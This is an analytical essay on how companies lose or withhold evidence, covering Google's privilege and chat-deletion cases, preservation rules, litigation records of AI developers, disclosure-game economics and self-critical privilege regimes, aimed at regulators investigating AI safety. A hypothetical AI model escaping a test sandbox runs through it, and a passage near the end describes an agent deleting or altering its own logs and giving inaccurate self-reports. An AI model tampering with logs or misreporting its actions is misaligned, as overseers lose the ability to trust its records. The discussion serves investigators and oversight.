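An employee can try to make an ordinary business email privileged by copying in a lawyer and asking them a question. If the company later withholds the email, the other side sees only a date, some names and a phrase such as "request for legal advice", and has to decide from these whether to challenge the privilege claim.

In March 2022, the US Justice Department accused Google of systematically misusing attorney-client privilege. According to ABA Journal's *Google gamed attorney-client privilege, DOJ says in sanctions motion*, the department said a programme called Communicate with Care had directed employees since 2016 to copy lawyers into everyday business emails and ask for advice. The lawyers often did not reply. Google responded that the government already had more than 4 million documents.

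A lawyer's silence on an email thread is weak evidence that employees included the lawyer only to claim privilege, since the lawyer may have telephoned or had nothing to add. The employees' own words are stronger evidence. The American Bar Association's *No, Adding an Attorney on an Email Does Not Automatically Make It* quotes a Google director asking whether someone could "put a lawyer on this thread" to make it privileged. Another employee asked a colleague who was not a lawyer to send an opinion in "a privileged email".

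Mehta called Google's labelling of emails as privileged "eyebrow raising" but probably not something he could punish, according to ABA Journal's *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising'*. In a separate case, the games company Epic accused Google of monopolising the distribution of Android apps. Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) wrote that trial testimony in that case had revealed improper claims of privilege by Google's employees, including its chief executive.

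An engineer who emails a lawyer to ask whether a sandbox failure must be reported to the state within 15 days is seeking genuine legal advice, so the email may be privileged. If the engineer explains the failure only in that email, the authority can still demand the test results but may never see the best account of what they meant.

### Google's disappearing chats

Google's internal chat system had a "history" setting that employees could turn on or off. In a filing in the search case, the Department of Justice said that Google kept most chats for 30 days to 18 months if history was on, but for only 24 hours if it was off. History was off by default for many chats. Google kept deleting history-off messages daily during the government's investigation and for more than two years after the government sued, until 8 February 2023.

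A company that expects a lawsuit has to stop deleting relevant material. Google told the employees concerned to preserve evidence but let them decide which chats to keep. A group of states argued in a motion, summarised by Edelman in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, that employees had to judge mid-conversation whether part of a chat might matter in court. People easily forget to change a setting, so this arrangement would have lost evidence even if everyone had acted in good faith.

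The states argued that Google had not. They cited a 2008 memo in which the company mentioned "significant legal and regulatory matters" and announced that chats would be off the record. They also cited training in which employees learned that an off-the-record chat was better than an email because Google would not keep it. These are an opponent's arguments, but the judges who examined the practice also criticized it.

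In the Epic case, Donato heard witnesses and reviewed documents about the missing chats. He found in March 2023 that Google had wilfully failed to preserve them and had intended to keep them from its opponents. He ordered Google to pay the legal costs of the dispute over the chats, and later told the jurors that they could infer that the deleted messages would have hurt Google's case. They found for Epic that December, though nobody knows how much the instruction influenced them. When Donato refused to overturn the verdict in 2024, he described a widespread understanding among Google's staff that they should discuss sensitive topics in ways that avoided preservation.

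Mehta declined to punish Google over the missing chats because they would not have changed his decision that it had broken the law. He said he was not condoning its conduct and warned that it might be punished next time. In April 2025 a third judge, Leonie Brinkema, also declined to penalize Google, in a case about online advertising. She thought its conduct might well deserve a penalty, but other evidence had established its liability.

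So the company faced a penalty for the lost chats mainly where they might have affected the result. This is reasonable in a lawsuit, where the aim is to decide who wins. But a safety regulator trying to learn why a test failed has lost the explanation regardless of who wins the case.

### The American notice of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the FTC issued a joint notice about self-deleting messages. Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ and FTC Signal That Companies Cannot Slack on Preserving Ephemeral Messages* explains that the agencies were adding these messages to the standard wording of their preservation letters, merger information requests, voluntary access requests and legal orders. This made it harder for a company to claim it had thought "documents" meant only emails and files.

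Miller Canfield's *FTC and DOJ Emphasize Companies' Duty to Preserve Ephemeral Messaging* reports that the agencies also planned to ask companies which messaging applications their staff used and how long the companies kept the data. The answers help officials interpret the records they receive. If officials know that a team worked mainly on Signal, which can delete messages automatically, they will not assume from a small email archive that the team had little to discuss. A company that ignored its duty to preserve messages could face criminal charges for obstruction, and McDermott's *FTC and DOJ* quotes a Justice Department official who described ephemeral messaging platforms as "designed to hide evidence".

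That description is too sweeping, because people also use disappearing messages to protect trade secrets, journalists' sources and their own privacy. The notice didn't ban them. It mostly restated companies' existing duty to preserve records, which generally begins when a company can reasonably expect an investigation or lawsuit. If the engineer's colleagues discuss the sandbox in March, their chat deletes itself the next day, and the model escapes in July, the company has probably broken no preservation rule, because nobody was investigating it in March.

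### Retention schedules and searches

Companies also delete emails and files on a schedule, for good reasons. EU data protection law, for example, forbids them to keep personal data longer than they need it. A message about the sandbox will be missing if the company deleted it after 12 months and the problem came to light in the fourteenth, even if the lawyers then suspended the schedule.

Messages that survive may be in files that nobody searches. In its competition lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI, xAI wanted OpenAI to search the files of Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment. 9to5Mac reports that the court refused. The decision was sensible, because Leike had worked on a separate project and had no part in the work with Apple. But it also means that a large lawsuit can produce thousands of documents from an AI developer and none from the files of the person who ran its alignment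 research. If that court file contained no safety warnings, this would be very weak evidence that nobody at OpenAI had raised any.

People also conduct company business through accounts that do not belong to the company. In the same lawsuit, the court ordered a search of Elon Musk's email accounts at SpaceX and Tesla. 9to5Mac reports that xAI's finance chief had emailed him about xAI business at his SpaceX address. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI argued that it did not control its employees' private messages on X, because California law bars employers from requesting access to staff accounts. According to SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang*, the judge nevertheless ordered the defendants to produce some of those messages. She also ordered OpenAI to produce Greg Brockman's diary, which the claimants knew about from *Musk v. Altman*.

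### What has come out about AI developers

The most detailed allegations about disappearing messages at an AI developer come from a competitor. In a February brief, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of systematically destroying evidence, citing a sworn statement by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said that senior staff discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, and that Musk set their messages to delete automatically within a week. He did not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in another case.

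He also said that xAI's executives chose shorter deletion times for more sensitive messages. If he is right, the least sensitive messages were the most likely to survive, and an investigator who read everything left would underestimate how much of the company's communication was sensitive.

The witness had since gone to work for OpenAI, which is a good reason for caution. xAI denied that its staff had used message-deleting tools for relevant messages, saying it was not aware of any such use. OpenAI objected that lawyers would not have seen messages that had disappeared. OpenAI's brief also cites judges' findings, which carry more weight. In 2022, during the dispute over Musk's purchase of Twitter, a Delaware court concluded that people on his side had probably let Signal delete relevant messages. In *Musk v. Altman*, the court said that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with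 the text messages Musk produced. Musk's lawsuit revealed a lot about OpenAI, but its record of his own communications may therefore be incomplete.

Apple, which is suing OpenAI over trade secrets, made a similar accusation on 31 August, when it told a court that OpenAI was destroying evidence. The Straits Times' *Apple says OpenAI is destroying evidence in trade secrets case* (2026) reports Apple's claim that a former iPhone engineer had told a colleague to destroy evidence. OpenAI called Apple's allegations a "witch hunt" in a filing the same day, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). Apple's accusation is not a court finding, and neither this case nor xAI's is about safety tests.

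Ilya Sutskever used disappearing email to send OpenAI's directors a memo about Sam Altman that covered safety reviews, among other things. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he testified that he was worried about leaks. He had not sent the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever's attempt to protect his complaint could easily have led to the loss of one of the best-known documents about OpenAI's management, but the memo survived and became an exhibit. He had written a similar memo about Greg Brockman and said that his lawyers had a copy. His lawyer told him not to reveal anything he had learned from his lawyers about who else might have one.

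Former employees can sometimes explain what the files leave out, unless they have agreed to keep quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former employees from most of these promises. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. These agreements do not normally stop people from answering questions under a legal order, but officials are less likely to know whom to question if nobody has spoken publicly.

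There is no good public evidence on whether AI developers lose evidence in several of the other ways. No public document so far appears to show a developer cancelling a test of a dangerous ability because managers feared the result, giving staff a list of words to avoid in safety discussions, or teaching them to copy in lawyers as Google did. They may not do these things, but most of what is known about Google emerged only after governments and a wealthy competitor had spent years suing it, and the comparable cases against AI developers are recent.

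### When the files look worse than the conduct

Some filters work in the opposite direction. An employee who expects trouble may write a memo mainly to be able to blame someone else later. The engineer might send a note that begins "I want it on record that I warned about isolation", without checking whether the sandbox works. The note will look far-sighted if the model later escapes, but otherwise nobody will ask to see it, or the dozen others the engineer sent about problems that never arose.

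Sutskever's memo shows that a written accusation can look much firmer than the knowledge behind it. One section, on the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati about Jason Kwon's opinion. Sutskever testified that he had never asked Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position. Since he had relied on Murati, her sworn testimony is a better source. He still thought second-hand knowledge was useful as a reason to investigate further, which is probably the right way to treat such a memo.

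Firms' records also contain jokes and early drafts, which can mislead readers. In 2020 Boeing released internal messages about its 737 MAX, two of which had crashed and killed 346 people. In one message, an employee wrote that the aircraft had been "designed by clowns", supervised by monkeys. This is decent evidence that the employee did not respect the people running the project, but an engineer could not use it to find a fault in the aircraft. Similarly, an early draft of a system card might call a safeguard "inadequate" because its author had not yet seen the results of a repair. If the final version left the word out, the draft would look damning.

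This puts companies that argue in writing at a disadvantage. Suppose staff at two developers have the same doubts about similar models. At one, they write 30 objections, managers answer most of them, and three remain unresolved at release. At the other, they raise the same doubts in meetings and nobody takes notes. The first company may well have made the better decision because its managers had to answer the objections, but only its files contain unresolved warnings that a journalist or prosecutor could quote.

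### Records that software makes

Software can record a test result whether or not anyone would find it embarrassing. A test log usually gives the model version, settings and score. An agent transcript contains the instructions an AI agent received, the actions it took and the responses it got. An access log lists who opened a file or used a system, and when. Nobody softens the wording of these records, and a company would find it hard to argue that a routine score was a request for legal advice.

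In the sandbox example, a transcript could show the model contacting a computer outside the test environment, even if the engineer told no one. An access log could show that the head of safety opened the transcript at 10:14 on Thursday. This would be useful evidence of what managers knew, although she may have opened the file without reading it. Neither record would show why she then approved the release.

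People still decide what the software records. A developer might log an agent's commands but not the replies from other computers, so a reader could see that the agent tried to break into them but not whether it succeeded. The software might also keep only the latest result of each test. In the invented release decision, Wednesday's lower result would then have replaced Monday's without anyone having to delete anything.

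Companies also delete logs, because they take up a lot of space and many contain private information. In May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because publishers suing it for copyright infringement wanted to search them for copies of their work. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users, and the requirement to keep new conversations ended that September. Internal tests involve fewer members of the public, so privacy is a weaker reason to delete those logs quickly, but long agent transcripts are expensive to store.

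An outsider may also struggle to use the records that survive. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two pools of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and to agree with the claimants on how to remove information that could identify users. Someone who read one log a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 815 years to read them all. Software can search them much faster, but an official has to know what to look for. A line in a test log that seems to show an escape may come from a harmless fault in the test software, and the people who can tell the difference usually work for the developer.

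An AI agent, unlike an ordinary product under test, could also alter the record of its own behaviour. If it has broad access to a company's computers, it may be able to change or delete files, including logs. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, for example by deleting logs to free disk space for a task. A log is much better evidence if a separate system stores it and the agent has no permission to change it. Investigators should ask for proof of both before they rely on a log that shows nothing wrong.

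They should also distinguish what the surrounding software recorded from what the agent wrote about itself. If an agent reports that it "completed the task within the sandbox", that is a statement by the system under test and may be wrong. Even its chain of thought is an uncertain guide, for the reason that emerged from METR's questions to Anthropic. Network records made by other computers are more reliable evidence of where the agent went. After the break-in at Hugging Face, investigators could compare the agents' messages to each other with what had happened on the company's machines.

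## What a missing document shows: reasoning from selected evidence

Companies lose some records and never create others, so an official who cannot find a document has to decide how much its absence shows. That depends on how likely the document was to exist and whether the company could choose to withhold it. Economists have studied choices to withhold information since about 1980, mostly using examples of sellers who know more about a product than their customers do.

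### When silence means bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can say nothing or be vague but cannot lie, because anyone can check the number after the sale. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty.

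The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose every developer has run a test that scores its model's safety from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), all scores are equally likely, and each developer wants its model to look as safe as possible to the regulator. If nobody publishes, the regulator can only assume the average, 0.5. Developers with scores above 0.5 then gain by publishing. The average among the rest is 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

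Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result with a model meant to cover regulated firms as well as salesmen. In the model, a company can always reveal exactly what it knows, so it stays silent only if the regulator will then rate it at least as highly as the truth warrants. But a rational regulator is right on average, so it cannot overrate some silent companies without underrating others, which would then speak up. The regulator therefore adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and companies disclose everything that matters. Grossman showed that the result holds even for a monopolist, so a regulator can use it without competition among developers.

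Disclosure can harm a company, for example by revealing trade secrets. In the safety example, suppose publishing hurts a company as much as losing 0.1 of its score in the regulator's eyes. A company with a score of 0.2 that publishes is then left with the equivalent of 0.1. If every company below 0.2 stays silent, the regulator assumes 0.1 for them, so the company at 0.2 gains nothing by publishing, and those below it would lose. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that such harm prevents unravelling only if some companies would do worse by publishing than by being assumed to have the lowest score.

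A regulator can reduce the risk of disclosure to a company by accepting results in confidence. If a company says it cannot publish a test because competitors would read it, and then refuses to show it to an official bound to secrecy, trade secrets become a much less convincing explanation for withholding it.

Companies can also leave out the date of a test. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models a case where everyone knows an observation is accurate but only its owner knows how old it is. If proving the date takes any money or effort, owners of recent observations may prove it while owners of old ones stay silent. AI developers often change their models, so readers have reason to suspect that an undated result in a system card is old.

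### When the company may have nothing to disclose

Unravelling requires the regulator to know that the company has evidence. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer could in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggested studying what happens when buyers cannot. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. His explanation was that investors cannot be sure the managers have the information. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the model further in 1988.

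Suppose again that a model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, but that the company has tested it only with probability p. A company that hasn't tested its model has no results to publish and cannot prove that it has none. A company that has tested will publish good results and withhold bad ones so that it looks like a company that never tested. Let t be the score above which it publishes.

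To find t, work out what the regulator should think of a silent company. It may not have tested, with probability 1 − p, in which case its average safety is 1/2. Or it may have tested and scored below t, with probability pt, in which case its average is t/2. The average over all silent companies is

((1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2) / (1 − p + pt).

A company that scores exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this average has to equal t. Rearranging gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

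t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

If p = 0.75, then t = (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 1/3. If p = 0.96, then t = (0.2 − 0.04) / 0.96 = 1/6. The proportion of silent companies that are hiding a result is 1 − √(1 − p).

| Chance that the company has tested (p) | It publishes scores above (t) | Silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 80% |
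| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

As p, the chance that a company has results to disclose, rises, companies hide fewer results, but a company that stays silent is more likely to be hiding one. Even when p is 99 per cent, companies with the worst results stay silent, because a few others really have nothing to show. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) notes that if the threshold for disclosure stays the same, raising p always makes a company's silence look more like concealment.

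A regulator that can prove a test took place therefore learns something when a company doesn't publish the result. Suppose p is 0.75 and a company stays silent, so the regulator estimates the company's safety at 1/3 on average. If the regulator then finds an invoice from a testing firm, it knows that the score was below 1/3 and should lower its estimate to 1/6, even without seeing the result. If companies know in advance that the regulator will always learn about their tests, p is effectively 1 and they have little to gain by hiding anything but the worst score.

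*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement that would provide this proof. A developer could block publication of an outside evaluator's findings, but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the evaluation. Under METR's Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, companies could leave without anyone outside knowing they had taken part. The paper cautions that disclosing only that a review happened gives outsiders no information about what evaluators found. But it does give them some information if the company was free to publish the findings and chose not to, though the company may have been protecting a trade secret.

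Such arrangements would matter because developers have promised little about publication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the policies of 12 companies and found that none committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to disclose stress tests, in which staff try to get past a safeguard, when the results suggest the safeguard is inadequate. Requiring companies to disclose at least that they ran such a test would make it harder to withhold the result.

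The model treats p as fixed, but a company that expects awkward questions about a test may decide not to run it. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies people who secretly choose what to learn before they choose what to reveal. Unless a regulator also requires the test, proof of testing puts pressure only on companies that test.

### A search that finds nothing

If an official investigating what managers knew searches the company's files directly and finds nothing relevant, the company may not have chosen to withhold anything. The official can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much the empty search should change their mind.

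Suppose the official starts with a 0.2 probability that managers knew of a serious defect. Let r be the chance that, if they knew, someone wrote it down in a recognisable form. Let s be the chance that such a document survives and the company produces it. If the managers did not know, assume that no such document exists. An empty search is then certain if they did not know and has a probability of 1 − rs if they did, so the probability that they knew becomes

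0.2(1 − rs) / (0.2(1 − rs) + 0.8).

In a group of 1,000 imaginary companies, 200 have managers who knew. If r = 0.8 and s = 0.9, the search finds a document at 200 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 144 of them. Managers knew at 56 of the 856 companies where it finds nothing, so finding nothing lowers the probability that managers knew from 0.2 to about 0.07. If r = 0.3 and s = 0.5, the search finds a document at only 30 companies. Managers knew at 170 of the other 970, so the probability falls only to about 0.18.

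In the latter case, the official has spent months on the search and learned almost nothing. A better search would add little. If staff write down only 30 per cent of what managers know, even a perfect search (s = 1) that finds nothing leaves a probability of about 0.15 that managers knew. The official would do better to question people. Suppose an interview under oath has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the knowledge if it exists, whatever happened to the documents. If the interview also produces nothing, the probability falls from 0.18 to about 0.10. Repeating the document search with the same terms would leave the probability at 0.18, because the second search would have the same gaps as the first.

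An official can sometimes estimate s by using copies of the company's messages that other organisations may hold, such as questions it sent to an outside evaluator. If the official already has 20 of these and the company's search produces 18 of them, s is probably around 0.9 for messages of that kind. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.99. It could also be lower for sensitive messages, which staff may have sent through an application that deletes them.

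Estimating r is harder, since there is no list of things that people failed to write down. The official could ask how staff recorded less embarrassing defects. If engineers wrote long reports on ten minor faults but nothing about the one that could have delayed the release, the gap is more suspicious than it would be at a company that never writes anything down.

### One alarming message

A search may also turn up a message that looks terrible, such as an engineer writing "this thing is going to hurt someone and nobody here cares". This alone doesn't show that the company is careless. People at careful companies also exaggerate, lose their tempers and make mistakes, and a large company has so many messages that some may look terrible anyway.

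Suppose one message in a million is this alarming at a careful company, and one in 10,000 at a careless one. If each company has 5 million messages, the careful one should have about 5 alarming messages and the careless one about 500. If a lawyer searches them all and shows a jury the worst one, the chance of finding at least one alarming message is over 99 per cent at either company. Someone who put the probability of carelessness at 0.2 before seeing the message should therefore still put it at about 0.2.

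Now suppose an official takes 1,000 messages at random and finds an alarming one among them. The chance of this is about 0.1 per cent at the careful company and 9.5 per cent at the careless one, so the discovery is 95 times as likely if the company is careless. This raises the probability of carelessness from 0.2 to 0.96. The same message can therefore be stronger or weaker evidence of the company's general conduct, depending on how it was found. Counting all the alarming messages would be more informative still, because the careful company has 5 and the careless one has 500.

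Milgrom's article also covers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one he was shown. An opposing lawyer does the reverse and picks the most damaging facts. If a rival's lawyers can choose ten exhibits from 5 million messages, the least damaging of the ten is a rough guide to how bad the remaining messages can be. If the lawyers had full access and wanted to show that the company was careless, ten mildly rude emails would be quite good evidence in the company's favour.

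Estimates in internal messages need similar caution. Milgrom discusses the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the most worried of many engineers has probably overestimated the danger. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 10 per cent of the time, and 40 engineers each estimate this rate, typically erring by 4 percentage points in either direction. The highest estimate will usually be close to 19 per cent, even though the engineers as a group are unbiased.

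None of this applies to a message that directly answers the official's question. In the invented release decision, the head of safety wrote that she had seen both test results. She is unlikely to have written that if it were untrue, so it is evidence of what she knew, however many other messages the official read before finding it. Similarly, if an engineer gives a time and an address for a model's escape, investigators can check the claim against network logs. If it is correct, they no longer need to ask whether the engineer tends to exaggerate.

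### Adverse inference

Courts have a way to deal with missing evidence called adverse inference, which allows a judge or jury to assume that evidence a party lost would have hurt its case. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs this for electronic information. The text reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 37* sets four main conditions:

- The party should have preserved the information because it was in a lawsuit or could reasonably foresee one.
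- It lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
- Nobody can restore the information or replace it from another source.
- The party intended to deprive its opponent of the information's use in the lawsuit.

If all four hold, a judge may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jurors that they may or must presume so, or end the case in the opponent's favour. The judge doesn't have to do any of these, and the rule's drafters advise against severe measures when the lost information was unimportant. If a jury decides the question of intent, it must find intent before it draws the inference. Judge Donato found intent before allowing the jurors in the Epic case to draw the inference against Google.

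Before the rule changed in December 2015, some federal appeals courts allowed the inference that lost evidence was damaging even if it had been lost through carelessness. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article on the change, these included the courts covering New York and California, and the change did not affect physical evidence. According to the drafters' note in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, information lost through carelessness might have favoured either side, so its loss does not suggest that it was damaging.

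Bayes' rule supports the drafters. Suppose a dishonest company would delete a set of messages 30 per cent of the time if they were damaging and 2 per cent of the time if they were harmless. Deletion is then 15 times as likely if the messages were damaging. If a faulty server destroys 5 per cent of all messages whatever they contain, the loss is not evidence of what they said. When careless loss is unfair to the other side, the judge can still order milder remedies, such as letting both sides present evidence about the loss or excluding a document that the missing one might have contradicted.

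Courts often refuse to draw the inference when a party asks for it. National Law Review's *Rethinking Discovery Obligations for Modern Digital Files* (2025) describes *Hubbard v. Crow*, in which the court refused the defendant's request for the inference. The defendant had asked for it because the claimants had not produced the unedited version of a podcast. The recording had existed only as a link in an email, and someone had later edited it at the claimants' request.

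These conditions limit the rule's usefulness for AI safety. It would not cover the engineers' chats about the sandbox, which were automatically deleted before anyone could foresee a lawsuit. Even if a safety regulation had required the developer to keep them, breaking that requirement would not by itself prove that the developer had breached its duty to keep evidence for the lawsuit, according to the drafters' note. State courts, where eight states are suing OpenAI, also have their own rules.

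Rule 37(e) applies only to lost information. When a party still has evidence but doesn't present it at trial, the rule leaves judges free to give juries the traditional missing-evidence instructions. This resembles Grossman's apples example, because the court knows the party could have shown the evidence.

An official deciding what to investigate next does not have to meet a court's standard. If a company carelessly loses files, that may be a good reason to ask for backups or question a witness, even if it would be unfair to fine the company on the assumption that the files were damaging.

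### Where the models break

The disclosure models assume that companies may stay silent but cannot mislead. Grossman had in mind facts that anyone can verify, such as the weight of a diamond. He noted that a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to check. An AI developer's statement that "we consider the risk low" is also too vague to check.

A company can also mislead with accurate numbers by repeating a test and publishing only a favourable result. Suppose the model in the invented release decision has a true success rate of 23 per cent. By luck, it will stay at or below the threshold of 20 successes in 100 about 28 per cent of the time. If the company runs the whole test five times, the chance of at least one result low enough to publish is roughly 80 per cent. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling commonly fails when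 readers don't know how much evidence a company has and the company cannot prove that it has no more. The regulator therefore needs to know how many tests the company ran, not only that it ran one.

Readers are not fully rational either. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough when someone withheld a number from them. This gives companies a reason to stay silent even when everyone knows they have tested. Suppose half of a company's readers assume that an undisclosed score is average, 0.5, while the rest reason correctly, and the company wants to raise its readers' average estimate of its score. It will then hide every score below 1/3. It would do the same if all its readers were rational but there was a 25 per cent chance that it had not tested.

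Even a perfectly rational regulator may fail to get companies to disclose evidence if it has too few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies decision-makers who have only a few possible actions. Suppose a regulator can either allow or block a release, and wants to allow it if the model's expected safety is at least 0.4. If every company stays silent, the expected safety is 0.5, so the regulator allows every release, including the most dangerous. No company gains by publishing its results, because its release is already allowed. The regulator could avoid this by blocking every company that shows no results, and those with safety above 0.4 would then publish.

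The Bayes calculations depend on judgements about the probability that managers knew (0.2), that someone wrote it down (0.8) and that the document would turn up (0.9). Two sensible officials could choose quite different numbers and still agree on what would change their decision. If they would drop an inquiry once the probability that managers knew fell below 0.1, then, starting from 0.2, the product rs would have to be at least 0.56. They don't need exact values to see that a company whose staff mostly talk by phone would not meet that threshold.

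## Rules that change what firms write down

If a company's engineers settle most questions by phone, an official will learn little even from a perfect search of its files. A law could make the engineers write more down, but they might keep their notes as bland as possible, because a regulator or an opposing lawyer could later use them to help prove that the company knew of a danger. One remedy is to promise that nobody will use frank internal criticism against the company. Opponents think this promise mostly helps companies hide what they know, and would rather require companies to keep records and fine those that don't.

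### The case for protecting self-criticism

Suppose the hypothetical company asks an engineer to audit its sandboxes. If she expects only colleagues to read the audit, she may write that three of the five can reach the internet and that two managers knew. If she expects a prosecutor to read it, she may instead write that there are "opportunities to strengthen isolation", and the company may fix less as a result. A regulator that promised not to read the audit would lose nothing if the frank version would not exist without that promise and the regulator could still inspect the sandboxes.

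The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted this argument for laboratories in 1978 and for medical device makers in 1996. In a later guide, FDA (2007), the agency told inspectors not to read or copy companies' internal quality audits during routine inspections, so that the audits would be "candid and meaningful". Inspectors could ask a company to certify that it had done the audits and corrected any faults. The FDA could still obtain the audits in a lawsuit, under a warrant or in some investigations of clinical trials. It also kept access to the records companies must make when they investigate product failures. For example, an inspector on a routine visit could not read an audit that found faults in a machine for soldering pacemakers, but could read the company's investigation of a pacemaker that had failed.

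The FDA ended this policy for medical devices on 2 February 2026. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* confirms that inspectors may now see internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, including those from before that date. Opening the older records is hard on auditors who wrote frankly because the FDA had promised not to look, and it may make people slower to trust similar promises.

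Manufacturers had warned that audits would become less complete and less useful if the FDA could demand them. The FDA replied in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) that other regulators could already demand these records, that companies kept them anyway, and that its inspectors already had access to much of the underlying data. The first point partly answers the objection, since manufacturers that sold devices abroad were already writing audits that foreign inspectors could read. But the FDA offered no evidence on whether those audits were less frank.

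It is too early to see the effect. *Another QMSR Town Hall* (Lenz, 2026) reports that inspectors will always ask for the audits in baseline inspections and before certain products are approved, and in other inspections when they find a related problem. By early May the FDA had done just over 100 inspections under the new rule (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*). A lawyer from Johnson & Johnson said the company was training its staff and being "more careful" with the language of its audits, which could mean fewer exaggerations or fewer admissions. Researchers could compare the number of serious faults recorded in audits before and after the change, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

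### Hospitals, pilots and the courts

Congress went further for hospitals in 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to a patient safety organisation, a government-listed body that studies such reports and advises hospitals. Under the U.S. Code, the analysis is then privileged against subpoenas, lawsuits and public records requests. The privilege does not cover medical records, other original records, or information that the hospital collected separately, even if the hospital sends copies to the organisation. If a nurse misreads a pump and gives a patient ten times the right dose, the privilege covers the hospital's analysis of why she misread it but not the record of the dose. PolicyRisk's *Privilege and confidentiality protections* lists exceptions, including one for material that a judge reads in private and finds to contain evidence of a crime.

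*The Patient Safety Organization Program*, a September 2025 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), found that the programme had helped some hospitals but had fallen short nationally, partly because doubts about the legal protection made some hospitals reluctant to share data. An earlier HHS OIG report, *Patient Safety Organizations*, was more positive. It found that more than half of hospitals took part, and that 80 per cent of those thought the feedback had helped prevent harm. But HHS OIG also found that 27 per cent of hospital patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, suffered harm in 2008, and 25 per cent in 2018. Nobody knows what the 2018 figure would have been without the programme, but any national benefit was evidently modest. HHS OIG also found that hospitals failed to capture half of the harm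 events, and a promise of secrecy can't lead hospitals to share events they haven't noticed.

American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported their own mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA removes their names before it shares the reports. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the mistake was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. The Federal Aviation Administration may still discover the error from radar and record a violation, but it waives the penalty.

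Companies have also asked American courts to recognise a general privilege for self-critical analysis. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge refused to make a hospital hand over the minutes of meetings about a patient's death. Many courts have since rejected the privilege or kept it very narrow. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an appeal court refused to protect safety reviews that a shipping company had carried out before a sailor was injured. It held that companies already have good reason to look for hazards, since accidents lead to lawsuits. In *FTC v. TRW* (1980), another appeal court noted that judges had consistently refused the privilege when a government agency wanted the documents, so an AI developer could hardly rely on it to keep a sandbox audit from the FTC.

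### What happened to reporting rates

The clearest figures come from aviation. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007) recalls that airlines and other operators complained, accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information, and half as many reports were filed in 1998 as in 1996. In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory, banned the authority from disclosing reports and barred prosecutions based on them. Two years later there was a "clear improvement in reporting", according to a paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Because all three changes were made together, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to confidentiality.

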